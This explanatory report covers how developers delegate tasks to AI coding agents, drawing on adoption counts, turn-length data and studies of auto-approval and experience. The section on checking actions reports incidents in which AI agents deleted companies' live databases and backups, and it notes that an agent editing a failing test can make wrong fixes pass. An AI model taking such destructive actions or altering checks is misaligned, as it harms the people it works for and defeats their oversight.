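# Delegation to AI coding agents and how it grows with user experience

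## What does a developer hand over to a coding agent?

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out a software task from a description in ordinary language. It reads and edits a program's files and runs commands, continuing until it finishes, it needs an answer, or someone stops it. Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, is a widely used example. Others are OpenAI's Codex, the code editor Cursor and GitHub Copilot in its agent mode. A chat assistant can also write code, but it only responds with text that the user must then apply, according to Anthropic's glossary for Claude Code.

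A developer who delegates to a coding agent gives it a task and some of the decisions about how to do it. Companies that sell agents hold the usage records, so much of the data comes from them on how much developers delegate, whether they delegate more with practice, and how that affects their checking of the work.

### One task from start to finish

Suppose a small hotel group runs a booking site, and guests in New York complain that the confirmation page shows their arrival date one day early. A developer starts a coding agent in the site's code folder, describes the complaint and asks it to propose a fix before editing anything.

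The agent searches the code for places that handle arrival dates. It then reads three files: the booking form, the code that saves bookings and the confirmation page. Each search, file read, edit or command counts as one action, or tool call. The agent uses the result of each action to choose the next, in a cycle that Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides into gathering context, taking action and verifying results. After four actions the agent has a diagnosis. The site saves an arrival date as midnight Greenwich time, and the guest's browser converts it to local time, which in New York is still the evening before. The agent offers two fixes. The site could show the date without converting it, which changes one file, or it could store plain calendar dates, which is cleaner but means converting every existing booking.

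There the agent stops and waits. A turn is the work between a human message and the point where the agent stops or the user stops it. A session is the whole continuous exchange, made up of turns. The developer picks the smaller fix, and that message opens the second turn. Claude Code also has a formal version of this planning step, called plan mode. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, edits normally stay blocked until the user approves a plan. The user can approve the plan and let the agent proceed, approve it but review each edit, or ask for more planning.

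Before the agent edits the confirmation page, it shows a permission prompt, which is a request for the user's approval before an action. In manual mode, Claude Code asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or reach the network. The developer approves. The agent adds a test, a short program that books a room as a guest in New York would and checks the date on the page. It asks to run a command that empties and refills the test database, and then runs all the site's tests. An older test fails. The agent finds that this test expected the wrong date, corrects it and reruns the tests, which pass.

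That turn took seven actions and six approvals. A developer who finds the approvals tiresome can switch on auto-approve, which lets the agent act without asking each time. (In Claude Code's auto mode, an automatic classifier decides whether to approve actions instead.) The developer can also step in at any time. Pressing Escape stops the agent at once, while a correction typed as it works reaches it after the current action, within the same turn.

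So far the fix exists only on the developer's machine. In a third turn, the agent records the edits as a commit, a reversible bundle of related changes with a short description. It then sends the commit to the team's shared copy of the code and opens a pull request, which proposes the changes for review before they join the main code. According to *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), other developers then normally inspect the code, ask for modifications and eventually merge it into the main branch, and the team later packages the project into a numbered release. Automated checks usually run alongside the review. GitHub's *About pull requests* lists tests, builds and code scans as examples.

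In code review, someone other than the author reads and approves a proposed change. Here, a colleague reads the changed lines, asks why the old test is different, accepts the answer and merges the change. When an agent writes the code, the developer who requested it is already in a reviewer's position, because they are reading code they didn't write.

### Three generations of tools

The developer in this example sat with the agent throughout, but people have also used AI coding tools in other ways. Demirer and colleagues sort the tools into autocomplete, "sync" agents and "async" agents.

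Autocomplete came first, with GitHub Copilot in June 2022. It suggests the next piece of code as the developer types. It would have helped with the date bug only after the developer had found the right file and started the fix. Sync agents, which spread from early 2025, work across many files while the developer watches, reviews intermediate results and approves changes.

An async agent works alone until the task is complete. GitHub introduced one on May 19, 2025. A developer assigns it an issue, which is an entry in the project's task list, as they would to a colleague. The agent starts up on a cloud computer, finds the relevant code, edits it, runs tests and opens a draft pull request. If the hotel's developer had worked this way, the agent would have chosen between the two remedies unless the original request had already settled it.

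In *The third era of AI software development*, Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell draws the same three-way division and gives a practical reason for the move to cloud agents, which his company sells. Sync agents need the developer's attention and compete for resources on the developer's machine, so one person can run only a few. Truell says cloud agents remove both limits. By his account, they also change what developers inspect, because they return logs, video recordings and live previews instead of a list of changed lines. A video of a confirmation page is good evidence that the page works, but it doesn't tell the developer anything about the code behind it.

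The categories overlap in use. Codex and Claude Code can run either way, and Demirer and colleagues concede that the practical distinction depends more on the size of the task and how closely the developer supervises it than on the technology.

### What changes hands

Autocomplete takes over little more than some of the typing, while a coding agent takes over nearly all of the typing and many of the decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) separates execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run) from planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done). In the sessions behind that report, people kept most of the planning and left most of the execution to the agent. The date fix followed this pattern: the developer chose the remedy and the agent worked out the code. But the agent can also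 influence planning. It drew up the list of remedies, and a developer is unlikely to choose an option they never hear of.

A developer can also hand over the checking. In the example, the agent ran the tests, wrote a new one and changed an old one that blocked its fix. The change was correct, but the same kind of change would have made the tests pass even if the fix had been wrong. A developer who relies only on those tests depends on the agent for both the fix and the evidence that it works.

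Demirer and colleagues build the need for human checking into an economic model of software production. Autocomplete multiplies the developer's own effort *h* by some factor *B*, giving *Bh*. Agents enter differently. If an agent generates an amount *a* of output, a person spends effort *h* on reviewing it, and each unit of that effort clears an amount *φ*, then the usable output is

min(*a*, *φh*).

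If an agent drafts twenty changes a day and a reviewer has two hours to check them at five changes an hour, only ten are usable, and a faster agent adds nothing. The person becomes unnecessary only as *φ* grows without limit, which is how the model defines full automation. The formula gives unreviewed output no value, which is a simplification because a team can merge code that nobody has read.

### The code and the actions

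A person can check the finished code or the actions the agent takes to produce it. A pull request is designed for checking the code. GitHub's *Pull requests* describes tabs for the discussion, commits, automated checks, changed lines and code scanning results, none of which records the commands the agent ran.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, therefore treats code review and the approval of actions as two separate checks. A command can delete data, and a file read can expose secrets, without leaving a trace in the code. For example, if a settings file on the developer's machine had mistakenly pointed to the live database, approving the command that emptied and refilled the hotel's test database would have erased every real booking. The pull request would have contained the same few correct lines, so the colleague would have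 had no reason to refuse it.

On April 24, 2026, a Cursor agent running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a small software company. It did so with a single call to the company's cloud provider, Railway, and the whole episode took nine seconds, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Railway later recovered the data and applied its 48-hour delay on deletions more widely, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*. The previous month, a Claude Code agent deleted the live database of DataTalks.Club, a site with a course platform, while trying to remove duplicates it had created by mistake. The cloud provider recovered that data too, according to TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*.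 These two cases show only that such harm is possible, not how often it occurs.

Mistakes in code are also easier to undo. Claude Code copies a file before editing it, so the user can restore the earlier version. These copies don't cover actions on databases, outside services or live deployments, and for those, Anthropic directs users to the permission settings.

### How researchers measure delegation

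Six measures recur in the research, most of them drawn from usage records. The values for the date fix are invented, like the task.

| Measure | What it counts | The date fix |
|---|---|---|
| Turn length | Time from the start of the agent's work until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it | 1, 6 and 1 minutes |
| Actions per prompt | Actions that follow one human message | 14 actions on 3 messages, or just under 5 |
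| Share of decisions | Portion of planning and of execution decisions that fall to the agent | Low for planning, high for execution |
| Auto-approve rate | Share of sessions that run without manual approval | Does not count towards it |
| Interruption rate | Share of turns that the user cuts short | 0 of 3 |
| Task size | Time a skilled person would need, or the price a freelancer would charge | About an hour |

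Turn length is the easiest measure to record, but Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) calls it an imperfect proxy. A faster model can do the same work in a shorter turn. For example, one version of Claude Opus 4.6 generates output 2.5 times as fast as the regular one, so it would cut a six-minute turn spent entirely on generating output to under two and a half minutes. Turns also get shorter when an agent starts subagents to work on parts of a job at the same time, and longer when the computer is slow. Delegation can therefore rise while turn lengths stay flat. Definitions of a turn also vary. In *AI Agent Autonomy*, jellyfishresearch uses human input to separate turns, then groups them into sessions because sessions are better suited to measuring productivity.

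Counting an agent's actions measures delegation without relying on time. Anthropic found about ten actions per prompt and about four turns in a typical session between October 2025 and April 2026, so the date fix is a small job by this measure. But reading a file counts as much as deleting a database, and an agent that searches through twenty files scores higher than one that opens the right file first.

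The share of decisions is the measure closest to what delegation means, and it is the hardest to measure reliably. A model has to read the session's transcript, list the meaningful decisions and attribute each one to the user or the agent. Attribution is unclear when, for example, the agent proposes two fixes and the developer picks one. Anthropic's classifiers agreed with a strong reference model on a majority of sessions, but they could still have disagreed on many.

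An auto-approve rate reflects both the user's choice and the product's default. Claude Code used to ask about each action unless the user changed the setting. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from August 14 new sessions on several plans would start in auto mode, so a session without prompts may now mean only that the user didn't change the setting. The rate can also understate delegation, because users can write rules that approve certain commands in advance. By June 2026 nearly half of active command-line users had written at least one such rule for shell commands, so even a session under manual approval may produce few prompts.

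Interruptions are also hard to interpret, because they become more frequent both when people watch closely and when the agent does badly or the tasks get harder. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to carry on alone. A correction typed without stopping the agent may not count as an interruption, and a user who never interrupts may trust the agent or may be away from the computer.

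Task size describes the job itself, regardless of how closely anyone supervised it. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, expresses it as a time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. In early 2026 its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was nearly five hours, while only one turn in a thousand in Claude Code lasted longer than about 42 minutes. The first figure is how long a person would need and the second is how long the agent ran, so the gap between them doesn't measure unused capacity. METR's tests also have no user to interrupt and no real-world consequences. Anthropic instead estimates what a session's work would cost on a freelance marketplace. It regards those prices as coarse and uses them mainly to compare tasks over time.

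## How much work is handed over, and how has that grown?

The amount of delegated work grows when more people start using coding agents and when existing users hand over more. A vendor's usage records combine the two, so many new users can hide a change among existing ones. Researchers can use public code on GitHub to measure adoption separately, across vendors.

### Adoption on GitHub

Many agents leave traces in the projects they work on. For example, an agent may sign a commit as co-author or take its standing instructions from a file named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) searched 128,018 projects for traces of more than 50 agents and estimated that 22% to 29% of the projects had used an agent by February 21, 2026.

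The lower figure includes only projects with a visible trace of agent use. Robbes and colleagues found agent files, or an instruction to keep such files out of the shared code, in 15,467 projects. Another 12,951 had no such files but had commits or pull requests that an agent helped to write. The higher figure adds an estimate of hidden use. Only 61% of the projects with agent files also had detectable agent-assisted commits. If commits also reveal only 61% of agent users among projects without files, the 12,951 detected projects imply about 21,200 in all, and the total rises to 29%. Robbes and colleagues call this a very rough approximation. The lower figure is better supported, because they checked about 1,200 traces by hand and found at most 1% clearly false.

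The same team has repeated the count. The October estimate below comes from *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), and the April one from *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026).

| Date | Lower estimate | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-October 2025 | 15% | 19% |
| February 21, 2026 | 22% | 29% |
| Early April 2026 | 26% | 33% |
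| End of May 2026 | 32% | 38% |

By the lower estimate, adoption doubled in seven and a half months, and more than half of the increase came after February 21. The February sample included only public projects with at least ten stars (bookmarks from other users), 5,000 lines of code and 100 commits, so the figures don't cover private company code or the many small projects on the site.

The threshold for adoption is also low, since a project counts if it has had a single agent-assisted commit since January 2025, even if its developers have since stopped using the agent. In February, the median project with such commits had an agent's help in only 6.7% of its commits after adoption.

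Robbes and colleagues found signs of agents in 72% to 76% of 12,794 projects that began after late August 2025, as of early April 2026. Agents assisted with more than a fifth of the commits in 41% of the new adopting projects, compared with 21% of the older adopting projects. This contrast probably overstates how much new software in general depends on agents. A new project had to reach 100 commits within about seven months to enter the sample, which is easier with an agent, and many of the new projects are tools for AI agents. One developer accounted for 110 of the adopting projects, more than Microsoft did.

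Undetected agent use has the opposite effect. Commits with no sign of an agent added a median of 10 lines in the older projects and 29 in the new ones. Robbes and colleagues find it implausible that people suddenly began to write three times as much per commit, and suspect that agents wrote much of this code.

Commits that agents sign are larger than human ones. In the February data, limited here to projects with agent files, the median agent-assisted commit added 31 lines and the median human commit added 11. Commits that added more than 1,000 lines were almost twice as common among agent-assisted commits. Developers may be handing over larger pieces of work, but the difference could also arise because agents write longer code for the same job, or because developers who use them commit less often.

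Several products account for the spread. In February, 13,890 projects had traces of Copilot and 12,053 had traces of Claude Code, while Robbes and colleagues put the number for Codex at roughly 6,000.

### Typical turns and the longest ones

Anthropic used the length of turns in interactive Claude Code sessions to track how much work users hand over at a time. The median turn took about 45 seconds, and over the months before February 2026 it stayed between 40 and 55 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes around the start of October 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

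The median turn length can stay flat while the longest turns get longer, because most messages to an agent are small requests. Suppose a developer sends 200 messages a week, nearly all of them questions, minor corrections or requests to save the work. If the developer starts handing over one large task a week and the other 199 turns stay the same, the median doesn't change, but the longest turn may go from five minutes to an hour.

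New users also hold the median down. Suppose a person's typical turn lengthens from 40 seconds to 60 over several months of use. If the number of users doubles meanwhile, half of them are still near 40 seconds, and the overall median rises much less than an established user's does. Anthropic explains its stable median this way, since new users are less likely to give the agent full latitude. The data fit this explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, that most people's turns hardly changed.

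The 99.9th percentile turn length fell after mid-January. Anthropic suggests that people returned from the holidays and switched from hobby projects to narrower tasks at work. If so, some of the earlier rise may also have been seasonal. Anthropic's user base also doubled between January and mid-February, which could lower the figure on its own. In a million turns, the 99.9th percentile is the length of the 1,000th longest. If newcomers add another million turns, all of them short, it becomes the length of the 2,000th longest, so the figure falls even though no long turn has become shorter. Latent Space, an AI newsletter, saw a rebound in the same chart after Claude Opus 4.6 came out, but the series ends in mid-February, too early to confirm it.

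Later data include longer runs. In Claude Code telemetry from companies that use Jellyfish's software, jellyfishresearch found that the median session lasted one minute, the 99th percentile was 27 minutes, and the 99.9th percentile was 94 minutes.

The 94-minute figure covers whole sessions rather than single turns and includes time an agent spends waiting, so it doesn't mean that the longest runs doubled after January. One agent ran for more than three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process to finish. Another checked on something every ten minutes and produced no output. The medians aren't comparable either, because the telemetry counts in whole minutes and adds one, so a five-second turn counts as one minute.

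According to jellyfishresearch, the 99.9th percentile of turn length on Claude Opus 4.6 stayed at roughly 70 to 100 minutes for about two months. On Opus 4.7 it briefly passed 150 minutes and then settled near 90, so it remained high but did not climb steadily.

Very long turns also contribute only a small part of the work. In the Jellyfish data, the longest 0.1% of turns produced an average of 0.404 commits each, about twenty times the 0.020 for the shortest 90%. But they are so rare that in a thousand turns, the shortest 900 would produce about 18 commits in total and the longest one about 0.4.

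### Supervision of long turns

The Jellyfish data appear to show that people stop paying attention once an agent has run for an hour. Supervision, which jellyfishresearch defines as the share of a turn's time in which a human is actively involved, was low (30% or less) in 9% of turns below the 90th percentile of length and in 83% of the longest 0.1%.

The definition of a turn produces part of this pattern, though some people surely do walk away from long jobs. In the Jellyfish data, a turn begins after a minute with user input and ends just before the next such minute. If a developer types a correction an hour into a two-hour job, the job is recorded as two one-hour turns, so the longest turns can only come from jobs that nobody interrupts.

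Taken literally, the definition excludes any human involvement during a turn, so the percentage presumably includes some of the user's time before and after it. If so, longer runs would also lower the percentage through arithmetic alone. Two minutes of typing is half the total when the agent runs for two minutes, but about 2% when it runs for 94. Reading every line as it appears, without typing, would not count as involvement.

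Long turns with low supervision added about 11,800 net lines of code on average, roughly 11 times as many as long turns with high supervision. As jellyfishresearch acknowledges, the closely supervised tasks may have needed less code, and some of the unsupervised agents may have drifted from the goal.

### What people ask agents to do

Anthropic also used a model to sort about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions, from some 235,000 people, into nine kinds of work. Between October 2025 and April 2026, sessions for fixing broken code fell from 33% of the total to 19%. Operating software, which includes deploying and monitoring it, grew from 14% to 21%. Data analysis and document writing together grew from about 10% to 20%. In the example of the hotel's booking site, a smaller share of requests resembled the date fix, and a larger share resembled putting a new version online or working out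 why guests cancel.

The model's labels were sound where Anthropic could test them. Separate logs showed that more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code had changed some code. The reasons for the shift are less clear. Agents may have left fewer errors to clean up, or new users may have brought different work. Outside software, the fastest-growing occupations among users were management, sales and law. Because the figures are shares of a growing total, people may still have asked for more bug fixes in April than in October.

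The tasks also became more valuable. Anthropic's estimate of what a freelancer would charge for the average session's work, calibrated against real job postings, rose by 27% over the same months. The estimate rose by about 43% for building software, 34% for operating it and 32% for fixing it, so a shift towards more expensive kinds of work can't explain the whole increase. Since all three figures exceed 27%, the estimate must have risen less for other kinds of work, or the mix must have shifted towards cheaper ones.

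On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. The agent took about 16 actions per turn in sessions where it made most of the planning decisions, and about 8 in sessions where the user made most of the execution decisions. These are averages for the whole period, so they don't show whether users delegated more decisions over time.

Anthropic's data on turn lengths and tasks leave out non-interactive use, such as runs that a script starts with nobody in the conversation. Anthropic describes such use as a substantial share of activity. People are least involved in it, so the published figures probably understate how much work they delegate.

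### AI companies' own code and research

Anthropic's staff hand over far more coding to AI than contributors to the typical GitHub project do. Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code merged into the company's production code base before Claude Code became available as a research preview in February 2025, and more than 80% in May 2026. These figures come from a company report cited in State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents*, which corrects a widely shared post that misreported the share of code as a share of engineers.

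By September 2026, Claude was writing more than 90% of contributions to Anthropic's code base. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as the 2024 average. Both figures come from Anthropic's prospectus for its planned share sale, filed in October and amended in November, as reported in the Chinese financial news item *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (金融界, 2026).

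Anthropic, which sells the tool, did the counting each time. The May and September percentages may also use different units, since one describes merged code and the other describes contributions. More importantly, the share of code an agent writes doesn't measure its share of the decisions. In the date fix, the agent wrote every line, so by this measure the developer who chose the remedy and approved the edits would have contributed nothing. Code per engineer measures volume, so it grows when an agent writes 50 lines where a person would have written 20.

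Older data on how Anthropic employees supervise Claude Code measure delegation more directly. The company reports that between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled, so employees were not simply tolerating worse results. Claude judged which tasks were hard and which had succeeded.

Research is harder to count than code. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from about 1% early in the year. Anthropic used a scale from Epoch AI, an independent nonprofit, but applied it to its own work, with ratings from its own models. According to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026), a Reuters report, AI collaborated with people on more than 90% of the research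 and worked fully autonomously on none of it, so the work Claude led still had some human involvement.

That involvement can't mean watching each agent, because about 30,000 were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. The company screened every action before it ran. It made more than a billion of these screening decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 20,000 actions.

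Employees of a company that builds the agent know it very well, so their work is a poor guide to how others work. Even by the higher estimate, more than 60% of the established GitHub projects had not used an agent by the end of May 2026.

### What developers turn to

None of these figures show what people do with the effort they save. *More Than Productivity?* (Tang, Zhao and Karahanna, 2026) followed 2,305 GitHub developers over 33 weeks around May 2025, when GitHub introduced its asynchronous Copilot agent. It uses management theory's distinction between exploration (trying something new) and exploitation (refining and extending what already exists). For the hotel's developer, prototyping a loyalty scheme would be exploration, and the date fix would be exploitation.

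Developers who delegated did more exploration without doing less exploitation. They also took on higher-level roles in their collaborations, moving from making changes towards deciding on them. Tang and colleagues argue that the agent frees developers' attention for new tasks by taking over routine ones.

GitHub activity measures output, though, not hours worked. If agents now do much of the routine work, developers could be putting far less effort into maintenance while the recorded amount stays level. Early adopters of an agent may also have been about to start something new anyway. The 33-week period ended before adoption surged in early 2026, so it covers only developers who delegated to agents in 2025, when doing so was still unusual.

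## Do people delegate more as they gain experience with an agent?

Usage records suggest that they do. People who have run hundreds of Claude Code sessions let the agent work without asking permission about twice as often as newcomers. But people who keep using an agent that long may have been different from the start, so the records can't show how much any individual changed. Interviews and before-and-after data from Anthropic staff suggest that individuals do delegate more over time, although the models also improved over the same period.

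Experience can mean time spent using a particular agent (tenure), years of professional programming, or knowledge of a task's subject (domain expertise). A developer with twenty years in the profession may be new to Claude Code, and a hotel manager who has run 500 sessions may still not know how to program. Domain expertise varies by task. Anthropic counted about 12 agent actions per prompt in sessions where the user showed expert knowledge of the subject, and about 5 in novice sessions.

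### Approvals and interruptions in Claude Code

In a February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions chose full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share was over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also became more common, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. Both results cover interactive use by people who signed up after September 19, 2025.

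Anthropic thinks experienced users still supervise the agent, but in a different way, because they would presumably interrupt it less if they had stopped caring what it did. New users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to stop the agent midway. Experienced users let it run and step in when something goes wrong. In the hotel example, a new user would answer all six permission prompts during the date fix. An experienced user might answer none, but press Escape if the agent started to rewrite the booking form.

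Based on this interpretation, Anthropic argues that requiring human approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer, and that regulators should ask whether people can monitor the agent and intervene. This argument is much weaker if experienced users have stopped monitoring their agents.

The same study includes data on agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests two explanations. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more freedom. Only the second explanation involves experience, and Anthropic can't measure users' tenure in this data.

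### What the extra interruptions mean

Some of the rise in interruptions comes from the rise in auto-approve, because users on auto-approve have to interrupt the agent to object to an action, instead of objecting at the approval prompt. The size of this effect depends on how much interruption rates differ between users on auto-approve and users who approve each action.

Suppose users interrupt 4% of turns under manual approval and 9% under auto-approve, and these rates never change. When 20% of sessions run on auto-approve, the overall rate is

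0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 9% = 5%.

When 40% do, it is

0.6 × 4% + 0.4 × 9% = 6%.

The switch to auto-approve would then explain only one of the four percentage points. To explain all four, the two rates would have to be 1% and 21%. These calculations assume both kinds of session have the same number of turns. Such a large gap is possible but seems unlikely, so something else probably changed too.

Longer turns could account for much of the rest, because they give users more time to notice a problem. If users interrupt 5% of one-minute turns and pay the same attention throughout, they would interrupt about 9% of turns that last 1.8 minutes. Experienced users could therefore interrupt more turns without watching any more closely. Anthropic adds that these users may be attempting harder tasks.

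The averages also don't show whether the same people auto-approve and interrupt. Both rates could rise if some experienced users turned on auto-approve and never looked at the screen, while others kept manual approval and interrupted often. Comparing interruption rates in auto-approved and manual sessions at each level of experience would show whether this is happening.

The interruptions show that many experienced users are still present for at least part of the agent's work, but not that these users catch more mistakes. Even at the higher rate, users let 91% of turns finish uninterrupted, and nobody knows how many of those they watched. Anthropic expects the interruption rate to level off and sees signs that it already has among the most experienced users, but there are too few of them to be sure.

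### Who reaches 750 sessions

The auto-approve rate could double even if no user changed their behavior. Suppose 20 of 100 new users always auto-approve and the other 80 never do. All 20 auto-approvers keep using the agent, but only 30 of the others do, perhaps because the rest tire of the constant prompts. Of the 50 users who remain, 20 auto-approve, so the rate has risen from 20% to 40%.

This doesn't require most users to stay. If *p* is the share of new users who auto-approve, *a* is their chance of reaching 750 sessions and *m* is the chance for everyone else, then the auto-approve rate among those who get there is

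*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*m*).

If *p* is 20%, the result is 40% whenever *a* is about 2.7 times *m*. For example, suppose 8% of auto-approvers and 3% of the others reach 750 sessions. Out of 1,000 new users, 16 auto-approvers and 24 others would get that far, so auto-approvers would make up 40% of the users with 750 sessions.

A difference of that size is plausible because 750 sessions is a lot. The accounts in the study were at most five months old when Anthropic published it, so reaching 750 sessions meant averaging about five a day. These are unusually heavy users, and auto-approve may be part of the reason. A developer who doesn't have to answer prompts can run several agents at once and build up sessions faster. If so, auto-approve leads to long tenure rather than the reverse.

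Better models could also explain some of the increase. New users' sessions are spread over the whole study period, but nobody could reach 750 sessions in the first few weeks. The most experienced users' sessions therefore happened later on average, when better models were available. Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026. If all users trusted these models more, the auto-approve rate would rise with tenure even if experience had no effect.

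Experience with other agents biases the comparison in the opposite direction. A developer who has used Cursor for a year counts as a newcomer on their first day with Claude Code, but may turn on auto-approve immediately. This raises the auto-approve rate among newcomers and makes the effect of experience look smaller than it is.

The gradual rise in auto-approve may mean that trust builds steadily, as Anthropic suggests. It could also occur if users who auto-approve less drop out a few at a time, or if each user switches abruptly but at a different point, such as session 30 for one and session 300 for another, since the curve shows an average across users. Anthropic also smoothed the curves, which can make changes look more gradual.

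Some people did change their behavior, because manual approval used to be the default and every user on auto-approve had chosen it at some point. Anthropic acknowledges that part of the rise may come from users setting up the product to suit their preferences. Someone who hears about auto-approve in their third session and turns it on has changed their behavior without building much trust. Newcomers already used auto-approve in a fifth of their sessions, so much of this switching happened early.

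A direct test would look at the first 50 sessions of people who reached 750. If they auto-approved about 20% of those early sessions, experience, or something else that changed over the same months, altered their behavior. If they already auto-approved about 40%, they were more likely than other new users to auto-approve from the start. Anthropic can link a user's Claude Code sessions, but its post doesn't describe this comparison.

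With the research tool that Anthropic opened to three groups in 2026, outside researchers can't yet test whether individual users delegate more as they gain experience. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), each study draws a fresh random sample, and the tool doesn't support research that follows people over time. One of the groups, METR, received results from about 250,000 Claude Code conversations from before and after a model release. These results can show how overall usage changed after the release, but not whether any one person began to delegate more.

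A repeat of the original study would also measure something different, now that Anthropic has made auto mode the default on several plans.

### How Anthropic's engineers came to delegate more

Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025). On average, respondents said they had used Claude in 28% of their daily work a year earlier and now used it in 59%.

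Many interviewees described giving Claude harder tasks over time. One started with basic questions about the programming language Rust and later used Claude Code for all their coding. Another compared the process to learning to rely on Google Maps. This engineer first used Maps only for unfamiliar routes, much as they asked Claude for code in SQL, a database language they didn't know, but not in Python, which they did. They later used Maps for routes they mostly knew, and now they use it for their daily commute and take whatever detour it suggests.

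This engineer first trusted Claude with work where they most needed help, and later with work they could have done alone. Their colleagues disagreed about whether that is the right order. Some used Claude mainly outside their specialty to save time, while others kept to familiar areas where they could check the result. A security engineer recalled that Claude had once proposed a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", with a flaw that only someone with experience would recognize.

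The engineers tended to delegate tasks that were easy to check, self-contained, low-stakes or boring. Very small jobs often weren't worth delegating, and one engineer seldom used Claude for anything that would take less than ten minutes. Another said the biggest obstacle was that Claude started without their knowledge of the team's code. People usually kept high-level design for themselves, as well as decisions that depended on taste or knowledge of the organization. By these standards, the hotel's developer would delegate the date fix early on and keep the design of a loyalty scheme. But many interviewees said that which tasks they kept for themselves kept changing as models improved.

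Anthropic also compared how its staff used Claude Code in February and August 2025, with 200,000 session transcripts from the two periods.

| Average per transcript | February 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Longest run of actions without human input | 9.8 | 21.2 |
| Messages from the user | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Task complexity, from 1 to 5 | 3.2 | 3.8 |

On the complexity scale, 1 means basic edits and 5 means work that would take an expert weeks or months. A typical task at 3.2 was finding out why a Python program couldn't load one of its modules. A typical task at 3.8 was building a caching system, which stores results so a program doesn't have to recompute them. Design and planning, which the interviewees said they usually kept for themselves, rose from 1% of usage to nearly 10%.

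Dropouts are less of a concern here than in the tenure curves, because engineers at the company that makes Claude Code are unlikely to give it up because they dislike the prompts. But the transcripts come from two separate samples, so different employees may account for some of the change. The models also improved between February, when Claude Code had only just appeared, and August, when the staff had Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Experience and better models would both produce longer runs of actions and fewer messages, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

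The survey has its own weaknesses. About half of the respondents answered posts in internal channels, and the other half were contacted by direct message, which 31% of recipients answered. Enthusiasts were probably more likely to take part. The responses weren't anonymous, and respondents had to remember how they had worked a year earlier. The interviews are still useful evidence, because they describe changes in particular people.

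Most of these engineers still closely supervised what they delegated. More than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work. That was probably the lowest answer available, since Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* lists five ranges, starting at 0–20%, for the same question about the year ahead. Someone who went from fully delegating nothing to fully delegating 15% of their work would have given the same answer both times. Respondents also interpreted "fully delegate" differently. Some may have counted only work that needed no checking, while others may have included work that needed a light check.

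Respondents also estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have been done without Claude, such as nice-to-have dashboards that weren't worth building by hand. So an engineer can delegate more without giving up much of the work they already did.

Anthropic's June Economic Index report (2026) contains the first results of a much broader survey of about 9,700 users of Claude's chat, office and coding products. According to The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work*, 33% said AI could handle 30–60% of their tasks, 14% said 60–90%, and about 4% said their entire job. The headline overstates this, because its "half of Claude users" includes everyone who answered 30% or more. The question was also about what AI could do, so the answers don't show that people delegate more than Anthropic's engineers did in 2025.

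A few engineers deliberately limited how much they delegated because they worried about losing the coding skills they needed to supervise Claude. One sometimes did tasks by hand that Claude could have done. People like this could eventually delegate less as they gain experience with an agent.

### Long-standing users of the chat assistant

Data from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat assistant, appear to contradict the idea that people delegate more with experience. *Anthropic Economic Index report: Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else, using conversations from February 5 to 12, 2026. The longer-standing users were more likely to work back and forth with Claude and much less likely to give it a task and let it do the rest. The year before, Anthropic had suggested that people delegate more as they gain experience.

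The two findings are compatible because auto-approve gives an agent more freedom within a turn, while back-and-forth work means the user returns for another turn. An experienced user might let a coding agent build a whole page without approving any of the steps and then ask for five revisions.

People may also have moved their most delegated work off Claude.ai. Anthropic reports that coding has been shifting from Claude.ai to its developer platform, which includes Claude Code and has more automated use. A developer who used to ask Claude.ai for complete programs might now ask Claude Code instead. Their remaining chats would be mostly discussions, so they would look more collaborative on Claude.ai even if they delegated more overall.

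The two studies also define experience differently, one by number of sessions and the other by account age. The accounts behind the auto-approve curve all opened after September 19, so they were less than five months old in early February and none would count as long-standing. Under the account-age definition, someone who joined in 2024 and chats once a month would count as more experienced than a Claude Code user from this group with 750 sessions.

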